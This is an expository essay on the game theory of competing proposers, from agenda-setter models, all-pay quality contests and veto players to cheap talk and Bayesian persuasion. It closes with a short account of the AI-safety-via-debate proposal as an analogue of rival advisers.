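Finally, suppose that both ideals are 3. Every outcome from 1 to 2 is now a Nash equilibrium, for the same reason as before. But neither proposer gains by undercutting the other, since a lower draft would move policy further from what they both want. After the two rounds of removal, both write 2, which is the best outcome either could get, given what she will accept. If they wrote in turn, the first would write 2 and the second would leave it unchanged.

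The chooser gets the same outcome as she would with a sole proposer. Each of the two rivals has written what he would have written alone, without agreeing to anything or holding back, so banning communication between them would make no difference.

Romer and Rosenthal traced the agenda-setter's power to barriers to entry, since voters can't hold out for a better proposal if nobody else can make one. Here a second proposer has entered freely, and the power remains. So what the competitors want determines whether competition for the setter's position removes that power.

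She still benefits from being able to refuse, because the fallback stops the proposers at 2 in the line game. In an election, by contrast, somebody takes office whatever the voters think of the candidates. If both candidates' ideals were 3, they could both stand at 3 and one would win. *Electoral Competition with Policy-Motivated Candidates* (Duggan and Fey, 2004) gives an example of this kind in which both candidates are to the left of the only voter. The nearer candidate stands at his own ideal and wins, and neither can gain by moving.

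### Adding a small private prize

Suppose both ideals are still 3, but the winner also receives a small fee. The fee is worth 0.1 to him, meaning he would accept an outcome 0.1 units further from his ideal to get it. Duggan calls this combination mixed motivation.

If both proposers write 2, each has an even chance of the fee, and that chance is worth 0.05. A proposer who writes 1.99 instead wins for certain. He gives up 0.01 in policy and gains 0.05 in expected fees. Each proposer has the same incentive to undercut when both write 1.99, 1.5 or 1.01, so the only equilibrium is for both to write 1.

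Each proposer expects to collect half of a fee worth 0.1, but policy ends up a full unit further from what they both want. They would be better off if the fee didn't exist, or if they could agree to share it. The fee is a bargain for the chooser, or whoever pays it.

Such a small prize has a large effect because of how she chooses. Any improvement in a draft, however small, turns an even chance of winning into a certainty, so making it gains the proposer half the prize. Duggan and Fey leave prizes out of their main model because even a small weight on winning adds a jump to the candidates' payoffs.

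If proposers can't make tiny improvements, the prize has to be larger. Suppose that drafts come in steps of 0.1, as budgets come in round numbers. A proposer who undercuts a rival then gives up 0.1 and still gains only half the prize, so a prize worth less than 0.2 has no effect.

A chooser might hope that competition favours proposers who mainly want the prize, since they have less reason to hold out for their own policy. Callander's *Political Motivations* (2008) offers some support for this, using a model in which each of two candidates may care about either office or policy, and behaviour after the election also matters. Office-seekers have only a limited advantage, and candidates who care about policy still win a significant fraction of elections.

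### How the fallback matters

A sole proposer gains from a worse fallback because the chooser will accept more to avoid it. Whether a second proposer ends this depends on his ideal and on the prize:

| Fallback | One proposer at 3 | Rivals at -1 and 3 | Rivals at 1.4 and 3 | Both at 3, no prize | Both at 3, small prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.4 | 2 | 1 |
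| -1 | 3 | 1 | 1.4 | 3 | 1 |
| -2 | 3 | 1 | 1.4 | 3 | 1 |

When the rivals are at -1 and 3, a worse fallback doesn't hurt her, however bad it gets, because she can always choose a better draft. But if both rivals are at 3 and there is no prize, a worse fallback hurts her exactly as much as it does with one proposer.

A bad fallback makes a rival proposer more valuable to the voter if the rival is on the other side from the first proposer, but not if the two agree. Voters who face school closures if they reject a budget would gain nothing from a second superintendent with the same aims, but they would gain from a taxpayers' association that could put its own budget on the ballot, even if the association wanted to spend less than they do.

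### When the chooser makes mistakes

So far, the chooser has always spotted the nearer draft. A busy reader comparing two long documents may not. Suppose that she sometimes picks the worse draft, but does so less often when the difference is large. Call a draft's lead the amount by which it is nearer to her ideal than the rival's draft, and let k be the lead at which she stops making mistakes. The chance that a draft wins is

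$$P=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\text{lead}}{2k}$$

for any lead up to k. If k is 0.5, a draft that is 0.1 nearer wins 60 percent of the time. She still refuses anything worse than the fallback.

This is enough to cancel the effect of the small fee. Suppose again that both ideals are 3, the fee is worth 0.1, and both proposers have written 2. If one of them lowers his draft to 1.9, his chance of winning rises from 50 to 60 percent, which adds 0.01 to his expected fee. But there is a 60 percent chance that policy will be 0.1 lower, an expected loss of 0.06, so he is better off leaving his draft at 2.

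More generally, a small cut of size d raises his chance of winning by d/2k, so if the prize is worth w, he gains wd/2k on average. The cut also costs him d about half the time, for an average loss of d/2. Undercutting therefore pays only if w is greater than k. If her judgement is perfect, k is 0 and any prize is enough to make undercutting pay, but otherwise a prize smaller than k has no effect. Even if both proposers started at 1, each would want to write a little more than the other, and their drafts would rise back to 2.

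Bracketing is much more robust to mistakes. With ideals of -1 and 3 and no prize, the proposers settle at 0.75 and 1.25 instead of both writing 1, because a proposer who moves away from 1 still has some chance of winning. Moving another 0.01 away would gain a proposer 0.01 about half the time, or 0.005 on average. It would also raise his chance of losing to a draft half a unit worse for him by 1 percentage point, an expected loss of 0.005. In general, each draft is k/2 from her ideal, so small mistakes do little damage.

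The table compares a chooser who makes no mistakes with one whose k is 0.5:

| Rivals' ideals | Prize | Outcome without mistakes | Outcome with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| -1 and 3 | None | 1 | 0.75 or 1.25, equally often |
| 1.4 and 3 | None | 1.4 | 1.4 three times in four, otherwise 1.65 |
| 3 and 3 | None | 2 | 2 |
| 3 and 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 and 3 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

The literature on elections usually attributes the uncertainty to candidates, who don't know exactly what voters want, rather than to mistakes by voters. Duggan reports a general result, due to Wittman, Calvert and others, that candidates who care about policy then never take the same position in equilibrium. If they did, at least one of them could move towards his own ideal and still have some chance of winning. Calvert and Roemer showed that the gap between the candidates' positions shrinks to zero as the uncertainty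 does.

In Duggan's example, the candidates' ideal policies are 0 and 1, and the voter's ideal is equally likely to be anywhere in between. Each candidate's loss grows with the square of the distance between the policy and his ideal. The candidates settle at 1/4 and 3/4. This gap helps the voter, who knows her own ideal and can pick the nearer candidate. The policy she gets is on average 1/8 from her ideal, compared with 1/4 if both candidates stood at 1/2. Differing proposals therefore help a chooser when the proposers are unsure what she wants, although they harm her if she can't tell which proposal is better.

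With some patterns of uncertainty, no pair of positions is stable. Duggan describes a case in which a candidate whose rival stands at about 0.6 must choose between a policy of about 0.2, which he likes, and one of about 0.4, which is more likely to win. His best reply jumps from one to the other, and his rival's best reply also jumps. The candidates then have to choose their positions unpredictably, although they mostly stay close to the voter's ideal if the uncertainty is small.

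*Electoral Competition into Collective Policymaking* (Bos and Judd, 2025) suggests another reason for rivals to keep their positions apart. It extends the competition that Wittman and Calvert studied by having the winner join a body in which several members can make proposals and one can veto them. If a moderate wins, the vetoing member can hold out for more, which limits what extreme members can pass. A party with powerful extreme allies in the body therefore has less reason to nominate a moderate. In centrist constituencies, this makes the party with weaker proposal rights more likely to win. Likewise, the author of a draft may face less pressure to moderate it if others can still amend it after it wins.

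A larger prize may not always bring rivals' positions closer together either. *Polarization and pandering in common interest elections* presents a model in which candidates can take polarised positions even when they are highly motivated to win, so raising politicians' salaries may have little effect. Candidates who care enough about office do move to the centre in that model, but the prize needed may be far larger than the token fee that works in the line game.

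### Biases that differ only slightly

Most drafts cover more than one issue, and two proposers are unlikely to agree on everything. In theory, a small disagreement is enough to restore competition. Suppose policy has two parts, the chooser's ideal is (1, 0), and the fallback is (0, 0). One proposer's ideal is (3, 0.2) and the other's is (3, -0.2), so they have the same large bias on the first part and disagree slightly on the second.

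If both write (2, 0), the first proposer can move his draft slightly towards his own side on the second part and slightly towards the chooser on the first, a change both he and the chooser prefer. The second proposer can respond in the same way. Duggan and Fey's analysis implies that when a single chooser judges policies by their distance from her ideal, this continues until both proposers reach that ideal, unless their own ideals lie in exactly the same direction from hers.

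On this reasoning, two rivals would almost never share a bias closely enough to keep it. But rivals with nearly the same bias have very little incentive to compete. At (2, 0), the first proposer is 1.02 units from his ideal, and the best draft that could win would bring him only 0.01 units closer. He would be put off if redrafting took even a little effort, or if the chooser sometimes overlooked small improvements. In practice, proposers with nearly identical biases are likely to behave like proposers with identical ones.

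### Adding more proposers

The number of proposers matters less than which way they are biased and whether the winner gets a prize. If every proposer wants more than the chooser does and there is no prize, the two rounds of removal work the same way for twenty proposers as for two. The chooser gets the lowest of the proposers' ideals, or 2 if all their ideals are above 2. Twenty proposers at 3 therefore give her 2. Adding one at 1.4 would lower the outcome to 1.4, and adding one at -1 would lower it to 1.

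More rivals don't greatly reduce the prize that she needs to offer either. When N proposers have all written the same draft, each has one chance in N of winning, and undercutting makes it a certainty. If the smallest possible cut costs s, undercutting pays when

$$w>\frac{N}{N-1}\,s$$

With steps of 0.1, two proposers need a prize above 0.2 and ten need one above 0.11. Adding more rivals can't bring the required prize below 0.1. Under the logit rule, a common model of noisy choice, the prize needed to start undercutting falls with the number of proposers in the same proportion.

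Extra proposers help if their ideals vary, because one may be close to hers. If each ideal is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 3, independently of the others, the average outcome is 1.75 with one proposer, 1.58 with two and 1.20 with nine. If each ideal is instead as likely to be below hers as above it, two proposers have ideals on both sides of hers half of the time, and four do so seven times in eight.

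These figures all depend on the proposers' ideals being independent. Nine proposers who learned their views from the same teacher may be little better than one, and the same may be true of AI systems trained in similar ways. Finding one proposer who is biased the other way, or paying a worthwhile fee for the winning draft, would help more than adding several proposers who agree with the first.

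## Rivals whose drafts take effort to write

So far we have assumed that drafts take no effort to write and differ only in what they propose. Real drafts also differ in how well they are worked out. A plan for school vouchers can be full of loopholes or carefully costed, and even people who dislike vouchers would prefer the careful version if vouchers are coming anyway. A chooser who can't do this work herself depends on those who can. If there is only one such proposer, he can use her dependence to pull policy towards his own ideal. With a second proposer, both write drafts that are better for her, and she gains most when the two disagree strongly.

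### Quality as a source of power

In the model that Hirsch and Shotts (2015), in *Competitive Policy Development*, put forward, a draft has two parts. Its ideology, y, is its position on the policy line. Its quality, q, covers whatever all sides value, such as low costs or honest administration. A person whose ideal is x gets

$$u=q-(y-x)^2$$

from the policy that takes effect, and a proposer also subtracts what he spent on writing his draft. Each unit of quality costs him more than the one unit of benefit it brings him, so he won't produce any for its own sake. Quality also can't move from one draft to another. Hirsch and Shotts (2013), in *Competitive Policy Entrepreneurship*, an earlier version of the article, point out that knowing how to design a good voucher programme doesn't help anyone improve public schools. The chooser can see how good each draft is, which is a strong assumption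 when drafts are technical.

Suppose the chooser's ideal and the fallback are both at 0, and she can adopt any policy of zero quality without help. If drafts differed only in position, a proposer would have no power over her, because she already has what she wants. Now suppose there is a sole proposer whose ideal is 1, and each unit of quality takes the proposer 2 units of effort.

Moving policy from 0 to y is worth 2y − y² to him. She will agree only if the draft's quality makes up for the distance, so it needs a quality of y². The effort of producing that quality lowers his payoff by 2y², but he also values the quality itself, which raises his payoff by y². His net gain is 2y − 2y², which is largest when y is 0.5. He writes a draft at 0.5 with a quality of 0.25 and ends up 0.5 better off than under the fallback.

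The draft's quality adds 0.25 to the chooser's payoff and its position subtracts 0.25, so she gains nothing. The same quality at position 0 would have left her 0.25 better off, but she can't move it there. Hirsch and Shotts call this informal agenda power. The proposer has no special right to make proposals, and his only advantage is that nobody else has written anything as good.

### A contest in which the loser pays too

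A second proposer now enters with an ideal of -1 and the same costs. If the first still writes his draft at 0.5 with quality 0.25, the second can win with a draft at -0.5 and quality 0.26. This costs him 0.52, but he is far better off because he avoids a policy 1.5 units from his ideal.

The first proposer has then spent 0.5 on a draft that nobody adopts. Economists call this an all-pay contest because winners and losers both pay their bids.

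No fixed pair of drafts can be an equilibrium. If the chooser found the two drafts equally good, either proposer could win by adding a little quality. If she preferred one, the loser would write nothing to save effort. The winner could then go back to a draft she would barely accept, which would tempt the loser to compete again. In equilibrium, each proposer must therefore choose his draft unpredictably.

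In the only equilibrium, each proposer picks a distance from her ideal at random, with every distance from 0 to 0.5 equally likely, and writes a draft that far away on his own side. The further away the draft is, the more quality he gives it:

| Distance from her ideal | Quality | Value to the chooser | Chance of beating the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 50% |
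| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 0.77 | 100% |

On average, the decision-maker gains 0.35, compared with nothing from a sole proposer. The drafts furthest from her ideal are the best for her. A proposer who writes a very good draft is likely to win, so moving it closer to his own ideal is worth the effort, which would be wasted if he expected to lose.

On average, each proposer ends up 0.27 worse off than if neither had written a draft. But neither can avoid this loss by staying out alone, because his rival's draft would then take effect every time.

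### Why she gains from rivals who are far apart

When the chooser's ideal lies between those of two rivals whose drafts cost nothing, she gets her ideal however extreme they are. When quality takes effort, she does better if they are more extreme. The table shows how her average gain depends on the proposers' ideals and on the cost of a unit of quality:

| Proposers' ideals | Cost of quality | Chooser's average gain | Each proposer's gain |
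|---|---|---|---|
| -0.5 and 0.5 | 2 | 0.09 | -0.07 |
| -1 and 1 | 2 | 0.35 | -0.27 |
| -2 and 2 | 2 | 1.40 | -1.09 |
| -1 and 1 | 3 | 0.14 | -0.24 |
| -1 and 1 | 1.5 | 0.73 | -0.20 |
| -1 and 1 | 1.1 | 1.96 | 0.31 |

Doubling the distance between the rivals quadruples each one's gain from winning. A shift in policy from -0.5 to 0.5 is worth 2 to a proposer with an ideal of 1, but 4 to one with an ideal of 2. More distant rivals also write drafts that are further apart, so the outcome matters more to both and they work harder.

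A sole proposer with an ideal of 2 would care just as much, but he would write a draft at 1 with a quality of 1, which leaves the decision-maker exactly as well off as the fallback does. She benefits from a proposer's strong views only when a rival opposes him.

Making good drafts easier to write also helps her, although it leads to more extreme drafts. It helps the proposers only once good drafts already take little effort. Until then, making them easier to write can lead the proposers to compete so much harder that they lose more from the competition than they gain from the easier drafting.

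When drafts take effort to write, an ally of the chooser is no use as a rival to the first proposer. In their online appendix to *Competitive Policy Development*, Hirsch and Shotts consider a second proposer whose ideal policy is the same as the chooser's. Like her, he is indifferent between the fallback and the first proposer's draft, so he has no reason to put effort into a better one. He writes nothing, and the first proposer behaves like a monopolist. If drafts took no effort, the ally would write her ideal policy and she would get it.

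The chooser's gain from extreme rivals depends on their willingness to compromise. Hirsch and Shotts also study dogmatic proposers, who get a reward for a policy at exactly their own ideal and otherwise care only about quality. The reward grows in proportion to the distance between their ideal and the chooser's, but the quality they need to win her over grows with the square of that distance. Polarisation therefore helps her up to a point and then hurts her. Beyond a certain distance, neither proposer finds it worthwhile to write a draft, and she gets the fallback.

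Another kind of partisanship helps her. If each side places less value on the other's good work, losing is worse and both write better drafts, but sabotage also becomes more tempting. When producing a unit of quality takes 2 units of effort, proposers who fully value each other's work leave rival drafts alone as long as destroying a unit of quality takes at least 1 unit of effort, because a proposer who damages a draft that wins anyway has to live with the damage. A proposer who places no value on his rival's work lacks this reason for restraint, so destroying a unit of quality must take at least 2 units of effort to deter him.

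### When one side nearly always wins

Rivals are rarely this evenly matched. In the usual all-pay contest, where they compete for a private prize, any imbalance hurts the chooser. The weaker rival expects to lose and makes less effort, so the stronger one doesn't need to try as hard.

Hirsch (2025), in *Productive Policy Competition and Asymmetric Extremism*, finds that this changes when the proposers care about policy. The stronger rival is the more extreme one, because he cares more about moving the outcome. Keep one ideal at -1 and the cost of quality at 2, and move the other ideal outwards:

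| Proposers' ideals | How often the moderate writes a draft | How often the extremist wins | Chooser's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| -1 and 1 | Always | 50% | 0.35 |
| -1 and 3 | 26% | 86% | 0.98 |
| -1 and 10 | 7% | 96% | 3.1 |

The first row has no extremist, so its 50 percent applies to either proposer. In the other rows, the moderate mostly gives up, yet the chooser gains more than before.

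When the proposers' ideals are -1 and 3, she sees only the extremist's draft about three times in four. Even then she gains 0.87 on average, though an observer might mistake him for a monopolist. A monopolist with an ideal of 3 would leave her no better off, because he would write a draft at 1.5 with a quality of 2.25. The extremist's draft is at 1.29 on average, with a quality of about 2.55.

The extremist works hard on his draft to keep the moderate from competing. Proposers take more extreme positions when they are surer of winning, so if the moderate dropped out, he could expect a policy he would hate. This gives him a reason to return unless the extremist's draft is so good that beating it isn't worth the effort. The number of drafts the decision-maker receives is therefore a poor measure of how much competition there is.

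Hirsch shows that two features of the model are needed for this result. If proposers can't choose their positions, the chooser no longer benefits from an imbalance. The same is true if proposers get a fixed payoff when they lose, since they then have no reason to fear a particular rival's policy. The result still holds if the model instead uses preferences that are linear in policy and costs that rise with the square of quality.

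Much of this comes from losses to the moderate. When his rival's ideal moves from 1 to 3, his loss compared with the fallback grows from 0.27 to 1.71, even though the winning drafts are of higher quality.

Unequal skill has almost the same effects as unequal extremism. Suppose the ideals are -1 and 1, but one proposer needs 1.5 units of effort for each unit of quality while the other still needs 2. The less skilled proposer writes nothing half the time and loses three contests in four. The chooser's average gain rises from 0.35 to 0.48. The skilled proposer also writes more extreme drafts, although his ideal is no more extreme than his rival's. Hirsch concludes that an observer can't work out how extreme somebody's views are just from the drafts he writes, and that a legislature can't give one side "non-partisan" staff or money without also shifting policy towards that side.

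Adding proposers may have no effect. Hirsch and Shotts show that if two equally matched rivals are already competing, any number of others who are no more extreme and no more skilled can stay out in equilibrium. A third competitor did make a large difference in the laboratory price contests, but losing bidders there paid nothing.

### When somebody else can block the draft

In many institutions, a draft needs more than the chooser's approval. A president may veto a bill, or a minority of senators may block it. Hirsch and Shotts (2015), in *Veto Players and Policy Entrepreneurship*, add people who can't choose a draft but can insist on keeping the fallback. The effect on the chooser depends mainly on where the fallback is.

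The sole proposer from the earlier example, with an ideal of 1 and a cost of 2, may also face a veto player whose ideal is -1 and who has so far kept policy there. The fallback is then -1, and the veto player accepts a draft only if its quality is at least the square of its distance from -1. The proposer's best draft is at 0 with a quality of 1. It leaves the veto player no better off than before, but it gives the chooser her ideal position and a quality of 1. Without the veto player, policy would have started at 0 and the proposer's draft would have left the chooser no better off.

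If the fallback is at 0 instead, the same veto player does harm. He already finds policy too far to the right, so he demands a lot of quality for any move further right. The proposer writes nothing, because writing an acceptable draft at y would lose him 2y².

This doesn't hurt the chooser when there is only one proposer, because she wasn't gaining from him anyway. But suppose there are proposers and veto players at both -1 and 1. If neither proposer expects the other to write a draft, neither writes one, and the chooser loses the 0.35 that competition would have brought her.

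A veto player can help her only if he leans the opposite way from a proposer. Even then, she benefits only if the proposer is skilled enough, and unhappy enough with the fallback, to put in the effort needed to win the veto player's consent. Defenders of the filibuster in the US Senate argue that extra hurdles lead to better laws, while critics complain of obstruction. In this model, either side can be right, depending on the fallback.

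Where two proposers could compete, the decision-maker gains most from veto players when only one proposer writes a draft. In that case, the fallback policy is so far to one side that the proposer on that side is content with it, while his opponent will work hard on a draft to change it. Hirsch and Shotts therefore warn against treating a lack of visible competition as proof that an institution isn't working.

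### Breaking a monopoly on drafting skill

Sometimes there is no second proposer, even as a threat. In *Policy-Development Monopolies*, Hirsch and Shotts (2015) study cases where only one party, such as a government agency or a rich interest group, can write good drafts. They apply their model to bureaucrats in Japan, among other cases. *Policy-Development Monopolies* (2018), the published version, looks at lobbying in state legislatures with term limits, bank regulation, and rule-making in US federal agencies. It considers three responses, and the example of a sole proposer with an ideal of 1 illustrates how each can work.

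The chooser can build up her own drafting staff. Suppose they produce a draft at 0 with a quality of 0.1 before the proposer writes his. He now has to match it, so he writes a draft at 0.5 with a quality of 0.35. She gains 0.1 even if she adopts his draft. But if her staff's costs are as high as his, she has spent 0.2 to gain 0.1. In this example, in-house drafting leaves her better off only if her staff can produce quality for less than it is worth to her.

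She could also respond by delegating the decision to an agent whose ideal is -0.5 and who would adopt that policy if nobody offered him a better one. The proposer's best draft is then at 0.25 with a quality of 0.5625. The agent gains nothing from it, but she gains 0.5. If she had demanded the same draft herself, her threat to refuse anything less wouldn't have been credible, whereas the agent really would refuse. But if the proposer fails to produce a draft, the agent adopts -0.5 and she is worse off than if she had kept the decision.

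She can also encourage a rival. Niskanen wanted legislatures to set up competing bureaus for much the same reason, but here her gain depends heavily on which rival she encourages. She gains nothing from a rival who agrees with her completely, 0.35 from one with an ideal of -1, and 0.98 from one with an ideal of -3. She may find it hard to give money to a group whose aims she dislikes as much as the first proposer's, particularly when the group closest to her own views is also asking for it.

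### The cost of the losing draft

An obvious objection to this kind of competition is that half the drafts are discarded. With ideals of -1 and 1, the two proposers' combined effort averages 1.24, compared with 0.5 for a sole proposer. About a quarter of the quality they produce goes into the losing draft and benefits nobody. Hirsch adds that the outcome is unpredictable, which everyone in the model dislikes.

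Adding up the gains and losses makes the objection look stronger. The chooser gains 0.35 and the two proposers lose 0.27 each, so together the three are 0.20 worse off than under the fallback, when nobody writes a draft. A monopoly is worse still, with a combined loss of 0.5. The sole proposer gains 0.5, the chooser gains nothing, and the person with an ideal of -1 loses 1.

But most policies affect far more than three people. Each additional person who shares the chooser's ideal also gains 0.35, and one such person is enough to make the total positive. The waste is serious when the policy matters mainly to those who draft it, as in a quarrel between two departments of a small firm. It matters much less for a national law, unless the public pays for both drafts.

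If she could avoid the waste by taking the best parts of both drafts, neither proposer would write anything. She would be free to move quality to any position and would always move it to 0, so neither proposer could use it to pull policy towards his ideal. Each unit of quality would then take 2 from him in effort and give him back only 1.

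## Choosers who cannot judge the drafts

So far, the chooser has understood the drafts well enough to compare them, apart from the occasional mistake, but many choosers can't do this. A minister may have to decide whether to approve a pension reform without knowing who would lose from it. All she can do is ask why its author chose this draft over the others he could have written. If there is only one author, she often ends up refusing drafts that would have helped her. Rival authors may be able to tell her what is wrong with each other's drafts, depending on their motives and on how much of what they say she can check.

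### A draft from a hidden basket

Ali, Mihm and Siga model this problem with a single proposer in *The Cherry-Picking Trap*. He sees a "basket" of viable policies and proposes one of them. The chooser never sees the basket. With some probability she is informed, meaning she learns what the proposed policy would do for him and for her. Otherwise she knows only that he has proposed something. He doesn't know whether she is informed.

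In the main example, a policy of type x is worth x to the proposer and 2 − x to the chooser, and the fallback is worth 0 to both. Both therefore benefit from policies with x below 2, but only the proposer benefits from those with x above 2. Each x is drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so higher values are less likely. About 86 percent of policies benefit both sides, and a randomly picked policy is worth 1 to the chooser on average.

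But if the chooser is never informed, the proposer offers the policy with the highest x in his basket rather than a random one, and she knows it. With three policies in the basket, the highest x averages 1.83, so she accepts, but with four it averages 2.08 and she refuses everything.

Suppose the basket holds eight policies and the chooser has a one-in-four chance of being informed. The proposer can propose his favourite policy overall, but if it harms her, she might accept it only when she is uninformed. Or he can propose his favourite among the policies that benefit both, which she would also accept when informed. If she always said yes when uninformed, he would propose harmful policies so often that she would lose on average. If she always said no when uninformed, he would gain nothing from proposing harmful policies, and she would do better to say yes. In the only equilibrium, she accepts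 about 17 percent of the time when she is uninformed.

The proposer then offers a mutually beneficial policy in about 84 percent of cases, but only about 34 percent of his proposals pass. The chooser is uninformed three-quarters of the time, and the proposals she occasionally accepts while uninformed account for 13 of those 34 percentage points. The other 21 come from cases where she is informed and the policy is good for her.

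Her suspicion is reasonable even though 84 percent of drafts would help her. Most of them would help her only a little, because he has picked the policy closest to 2, while a harmful draft can hurt her a lot, so on average the gains and losses cancel out.

Both sides would do better under other arrangements:

| How the draft is selected | Proposer's average gain | Chooser's average gain |
|---|---|---|
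| The proposer picks freely | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| The proposer can bind himself to mutually beneficial policies | 1.47 | 0.53 |
| A lottery picks from his basket | 0.90 | 1.03 |

When the proposer gives up control to a lottery, the proposer gains about 55 percent and the chooser gains ten times as much as before. More choice makes things worse, because the share of drafts that pass falls to 25 percent as the basket grows, even though nearly all the drafts are then mutually beneficial.

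The proposer and the chooser would also both gain if she were informed more often. In this example, each side's average gain rises in proportion to her chance of being informed until that chance reaches about two-thirds. The proposer behaves no better over this range, but more of his drafts pass. Anyone who could explain the draft to her would therefore help them both, and a rival might seem well placed to do it.

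### Several options from one author

Some institutions require a single proposer to offer several options. Under the "rule of three" that once governed US federal hiring, the personnel office had to send a manager three candidates.

A menu of two drafts can help because the author has to offer his second choice as well as his favorite. If the chooser is never informed, she picks blindly between them. When the author has four policies to choose from, the average x is 1.58 with a menu and 2.08 with a single draft, so she accepts the menu but would reject the single draft. She accepts a menu when he has up to six policies, compared with three for a single draft.

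With eight policies and a one-in-four chance that the chooser is informed, requiring the proposer to offer two options instead of one lowers the share of proposals that pass from about a third to about a quarter. A proposer with a single draft has to choose between winning over an informed chooser and exploiting an uninformed one. With two drafts, he can try both by pairing a policy that is just good enough for the chooser with another that benefits only him. An uninformed chooser cannot tell which is which, so she refuses both. The chooser is still slightly better off than with a single draft, because she can find the good option when she is informed, but the proposer is worse off.

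In large baskets, an uninformed chooser's decision depends on the share of the basket that the menu covers. In this example, the chooser will accept only if the menu includes at least 37 percent of the viable policies, so three candidates from a pool of a hundred would be far too few.

Two drafts from rivals differ from two by one author because each rival can submit his own first choice. Suppose again that the chooser is never informed, and that two proposers with the same tastes each have a basket of four policies. Each submits the policy with the highest x in his basket. Either draft would average 2.08, so she refuses both, although she would have accepted a menu of two from either proposer. But if one of them preferred low values of x, his draft would average 0.25 and be worth 1.75 to her. To benefit, she would need to know only which draft was his and what he wanted.

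A private prize doesn't solve the problem either. If the chooser can't see any difference between the drafts, improving one doesn't raise its author's chance of winning, however large the prize. Competition can help an uninformed chooser only by informing her, unless she already knows which rival shares her aims.

### Two experts with an axe to grind

Economists study this kind of information in models of cheap talk, in which an expert can say anything without penalty. Suppose the chooser's ideal policy is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An expert knows the number but wants policy to be 0.1 higher. If the chooser believed whatever figure he gave, he would report the true number plus 0.1.

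The chooser can believe the proposer only if he is vague. By Crawford and Sobel's 1982 analysis, the most he can credibly tell her is whether her ideal is above or below 0.3. She then picks the middle of the range he reports, which is 0.65 if above and 0.15 if below. If her ideal is exactly 0.3, his is 0.4, halfway between those two policies, so he likes them equally and has no reason to lie.

In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) add a second expert, who speaks after hearing the first. If both experts want a higher policy than the chooser does, she never gains from consulting both rather than only the less biased one. When the first expert exaggerates, the second has little reason to correct him, because he also wants a higher policy.

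If the experts are biased in opposite directions, the chooser always gains from consulting both, but one round of advice still doesn't reveal everything. Suppose one expert wants policy 0.1 higher than she does and the other wants it 0.1 lower. The high expert names a figure, and she subtracts 0.2 if the low expert objects. The low expert gains nothing by objecting to a true figure, because that would only move policy from 0.1 above his ideal to 0.1 below it. But the high expert can exaggerate by 0.3, draw an objection and get exactly the policy he wants. Krishna and Morgan show that adding a chance for rebuttal can bring out the whole truth.

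Their result for experts with the same bias depends on the second expert hearing the first one's report. If the experts instead report separately and she acts on the lower figure, telling the truth is an equilibrium, since a higher report changes nothing and a lower one hurts the expert who makes it. But this equilibrium is fragile, because neither expert loses anything by adding 0.1 to his report, and both gain if they both do so. It resembles the equilibria in which two proposers with the same bias write low drafts for no good reason.

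*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini 2002) finds that the chooser can do much better when policy covers more than one issue. For example, a minister planning a hospital might consult two experts, one who wants it bigger than she does and another who wants it further north. She can ask the first where to put it and the second how big to make it. Each shares her aims on the question he is asked, so both tell the truth, however strong their biases. Battaglini shows that suitable questions exist for almost any pair of biases, unless the two point in exactly the same direction or exactly opposite ones.

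This requires the chooser to know each expert's bias and the experts to know the facts exactly. It also requires that the facts can take any value. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008) show that experts may not reveal everything if the range of possible facts is limited.

In principle, the method works even for two rivals with nearly the same bias, such as the pair who both wanted 2 units more than the chooser on one issue and were 0.2 units either side of her on another. Her ideals on the two issues are a and b. She asks the rival who wants more of the second issue for a − 0.1b and the other for a + 0.1b, then works out a and b from their answers. If the first rival inflates his answer, policy moves slightly toward his ideal on the first issue but ten times as far away from it on the second. His bias on the first issue is ten times as large, so the two effects balance and he has no reason to lie.

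But if he makes an honest mistake of 0.1, her estimate of b is wrong by 0.5. The same mistake by one of the hospital experts would make her wrong by only 0.1. So experts who almost agree can in theory inform her fully, but small errors would ruin their advice. Market alignment, a condition on several AI providers serving one user, is also based on the idea of combining differently biased advisers.

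### Rivals who must publish what they find

Experts often can't lie outright, but they can choose what to investigate. Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) describes a prosecutor facing a judge who convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Thirty percent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor must publish whatever his investigation finds, so he designs one that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. Half of the defendants it incriminates are guilty, so the judge convicts all of them. They make up 60 percent of defendants, even though the judge knows that only 30 percent are guilty.

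A proposer can use the same technique. In *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining*, the chooser is unsure of her ideal policy, and the proposer decides what she can learn about it. When her loss grows with the square of the distance between the policy and her ideal, a test with two possible results is enough for him. If she would still reject his ideal after a favourable result, he proposes the highest policy she will accept, so she gains nothing from what she has learned.

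The outcome changes if the defendant has a lawyer who can also order tests. After an incriminating result, the chance of guilt is only a half, and a further test that clears some of the innocent would turn convictions into acquittals. The lawyer therefore has a reason to keep ordering tests until every innocent defendant goes free, which lowers the conviction rate to 30 percent. Adding a second prosecutor instead could leave the rate at 60 percent, because neither prosecutor would want to reveal more.

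*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) shows that if each party can, on its own, add any information to what the chooser has, competition never leaves her with less information than collusion would, whatever the parties want. Without this condition, competition may help her little, as when the police may examine the evidence but the lawyer may not. It can even reduce what she learns.

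The model also assumes that the chooser understands every result and draws the right conclusion from it. A chooser who can't judge a draft may not be able to judge a critique of it either, so we need experiments to find out how much she gains from rival proposers.

### AI debate

AI safety researchers have run many such experiments because they expect people to have trouble judging the work of very capable AI systems. In *AI Safety via Debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI systems argue over an answer in front of a human judge, who picks the winner. Each debater is rewarded for winning, which it does by exposing faults in what the other has said. The judge doesn't need to find two advisers with opposite biases, because the rules give the debaters opposing goals.

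The proposal in "AI safety via debate" depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute. Suppose a long argument contains one false step. The judge doesn't have time to check every step, but she can check the one that the other debater points out. A lone adviser would have no reason to point it out. The paper uses complexity theory to show that, with perfect debaters, a judge could in principle settle much harder questions than she could with one adviser.

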